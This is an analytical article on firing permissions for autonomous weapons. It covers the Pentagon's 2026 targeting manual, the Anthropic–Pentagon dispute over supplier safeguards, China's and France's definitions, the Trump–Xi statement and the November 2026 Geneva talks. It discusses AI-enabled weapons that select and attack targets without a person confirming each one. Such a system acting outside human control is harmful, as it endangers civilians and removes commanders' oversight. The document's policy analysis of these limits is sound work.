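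Their concern is reasonable. Suppose a program produces a list of 200 buildings and an officer assigns one bomb to each. A person selected every target, so the bombs are semi-autonomous under the directive. But the program may have made most of the decisions that matter, especially if the officer spent five seconds on each building.

Congress had not settled the defence bill by mid-November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain. Democrats, who introduced most of the Senate proposals, take control of both houses in January 2027. They would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

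### The targeting manual and the Pentagon's denial

In its targeting manual, revised in April 2026, the Pentagon expects AI to initiate actions while humans monitor. "Initiating" an action could mean proposing a target, moving a drone to look at one, or attacking one. Only the last would exceed a permission that requires a person to confirm each target.

According to NDTV, the same manual warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and makes commanders responsible for the timing and effects of attacks. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply any. The AI chapter is about the future, and a weapon built to implement its ideas would still have to comply with the directive.

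A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This is consistent with the manual because the official was describing the present. Phalanx and Patriot have been able to select and engage targets in automatic mode for decades, so the statement can be accurate only if "AI technologies" excludes the older rule-based software in such weapons. It therefore does not mean that a person approves every American shot.

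The manual and the statement therefore do not change the directive's scale of permissions. But they show that the Pentagon is planning for wider permissions while telling the public that it does not use them yet. The missing update to the directive would have to explain how the Pentagon intends to move from its current permissions to the wider ones.

### Whether a supplier may set limits

In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disputed who could set such limits. Hegseth had told the department in January to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon took coercive action against the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not reliable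 enough for fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's terms would have limited the permissions a commander could give a weapon that used its model. Anthropic wanted humans to make the final decision to use force, which would rule out weapons tight and anything looser for such a weapon, even where the law and the directive allowed them.

The Pentagon objected that commanders answer to an elected government, while suppliers do not, and that troops could die if a company switched off a system during a battle. The June memorandum adopts this view and requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without government approval.

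The company also had a good argument. A developer may know more than a commander about how often its software fails, and that knowledge should affect the firing permission no matter who has the final say. But a contract is a poor way to make sure it does, since the Pentagon can turn to a supplier with fewer conditions. Independent tests in conditions like those of the mission, with results that commanders have to see, would address the same concern without giving a company control over a military operation.

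The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is less likely to set permissions directly. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes its purpose as building and providing autonomous systems for the rest of the armed forces. The Senate committee's version of such a command would also develop doctrine and use its machines through the other combatant commands. The commanders running an operation would therefore still set its rules, but the new command could influence those rules through training and the settings it recommends.

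AUTOWARCOM's powers are unsettled. According to Vincent, the Pentagon wants to choose a commander by 7 January, and the project's leaders wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing authorities if Congress did not act. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about support in Congress.

### Ukraine, China and France

Ukraine reportedly requires people to verify targets, though it has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. If the requirement means that a person must confirm each target, it forbids weapons tight and every looser permission. But Ukraine has tested systems in Crimea that select their own targets, which suggests that the requirement has exceptions. At the UN talks in November, Ukraine was among the states that supported or were open to a binding agreement, according to LB.ua.

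China published a fuller position in a working paper for the UN talks in 2022. It divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

- it is lethal
- no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its mission
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills regardless of the conditions and the target
- it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations

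An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but people must always control it and be able to suspend it at any time.

If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, China's ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want to build. A drone ordered to attack anything that moves would be exempt if somebody could switch it off, or if its software never learned during a mission. The definition of an acceptable weapon is much stricter because it requires that people be able to suspend the weapon, which jamming can prevent. A drone that cannot be recalled but does not learn would be in neither category, and the paper does not settle whether a commander may use it.

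France has a rule that fits standing permissions more closely. In 2021 its Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined as systems able to change their own rules of operation and act without any assessment by the military command. It accepted "partially" autonomous weapons. A commander who has assessed the situation may let such a weapon identify, classify and attack targets within limits of time and space.

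Although it uses the word "partially", the French position allows a machine to find and attack targets on its own, either under "weapons tight" or when limited to a listed class of targets inside a marked area. It excludes a machine that widens its own permission. It seems to let commanders decide whether to order "weapons free", subject to the law of war. The French distinction is useful because it depends on who sets the limits, which investigators can check from the orders and the software, whereas China's depends partly on what a machine might learn to do.

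### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that neither government included this agreement in a written statement after the talks.

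Trump said the two sides had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). This wording resembles that of China's 2022 paper.

Even if both governments signed Bessent's version, it would not rule out any firing permission on the scale, because a commander who orders drones to attack anything that moves in a valley has been involved in the decision. To restrict permissions, an agreement would have to specify when a person takes part and what that person must know, for example by requiring somebody to approve each attack on a crewed ship. Such a shared rule could be valuable in the Taiwan Strait, where a mistake between uncrewed boats might lead to a much larger fight.

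### The elements agreed in Geneva

The main international talks on autonomous weapons have taken place since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and some mines. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal.

In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draw up "elements of an instrument", meaning the parts of an agreement that might or might not become binding. The group's chair told a preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement.

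Earlier drafts show what the states were bargaining over. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' December draft, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A weapon would normally meet this description under weapons tight or any looser permission, but not under a permission in which a person chooses each target. States could still dispute the word "identify". A state might argue that people had identified the target when they sent a drone to a petrol station, even though software then chose the propane tank.

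The drafts also used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that delegates spent part of their September 2025 session debating its meaning. The phrase combines the American term, "judgment", with the one campaigners prefer, "control". "Context-appropriate" allows for the difference between open sea and a city street, but it lets each state decide how much control a situation needs, much as "appropriate" does in the American directive.

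Support for moving to negotiations grew while the experts worked. Forty-two states made a joint statement at the September 2025 session. By August 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

### Ban some, regulate the rest

Many of these states and the Red Cross favour a two-part agreement that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. In its statement after the November conference, the Red Cross asked for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports.

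The ban would rule out the loosest permission, to attack anything that moves, wherever people might be present, because that order also targets anyone who walks. It would also forbid a "weapons tight" order against individual soldiers, however well the software recognised them. A machine could still attack a tank, even though the crew would probably die, because the target would be the vehicle.

The second part would determine how much freedom remained to attack equipment. The Red Cross wants limits on targets, duration, area and scale, which would favour permission to fire only on a listed class of target within a set area and time. Those limits would allow "weapons free" against incoming missiles, since almost nothing else fits the profile, but would hardly allow it on a road. A treaty that required only "context-appropriate" control would leave these choices to commanders and their governments.

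Supporters of this approach can argue that it applies the strictest rule to the hardest task, since software cannot reliably recognise a civilian or a surrendering soldier. It also avoids outlawing ship defences that have protected crews for decades. Opponents can argue that future software might distinguish people better than frightened soldiers do, in which case a permanent ban would lead to more deaths. States could meet that objection by reviewing the ban after a fixed period, which would be much easier than removing such weapons after armies had bought them in large numbers.

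### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement to prohibit or restrict these weapons. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach.

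The talks ran through the night. LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed stricter limits by drawing out the proceedings, and that the United States did not support binding rules. Early on 21 November the members agreed on a compromise that gives experts two more years to develop an instrument. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The mandate goes further than the previous one, which asked only for elements. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026, and the compromise does not commit them to one even by 2028. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and the Stop Killer Robots campaign called the result weakened,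 according to Khaama Press.

So far, the talks have not changed what a commander may order. Any state that wants wide permissions can still rely on its own reading of the law of war, and the consensus rule lets it block the next text too.

States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate outside the convention, where no single country can block them. Anews reports that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. A treaty made this way would bind only the states that joined it. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines is a precedent, which most countries joined but the United States, Russia and China did not.

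The ban on anti-personnel mines made them much less common, but Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine because they wanted mines for their own defence. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could face the same difficulty, because a country that expects to be invaded by a larger army and to fight under heavy jamming has the most reason to want such weapons.
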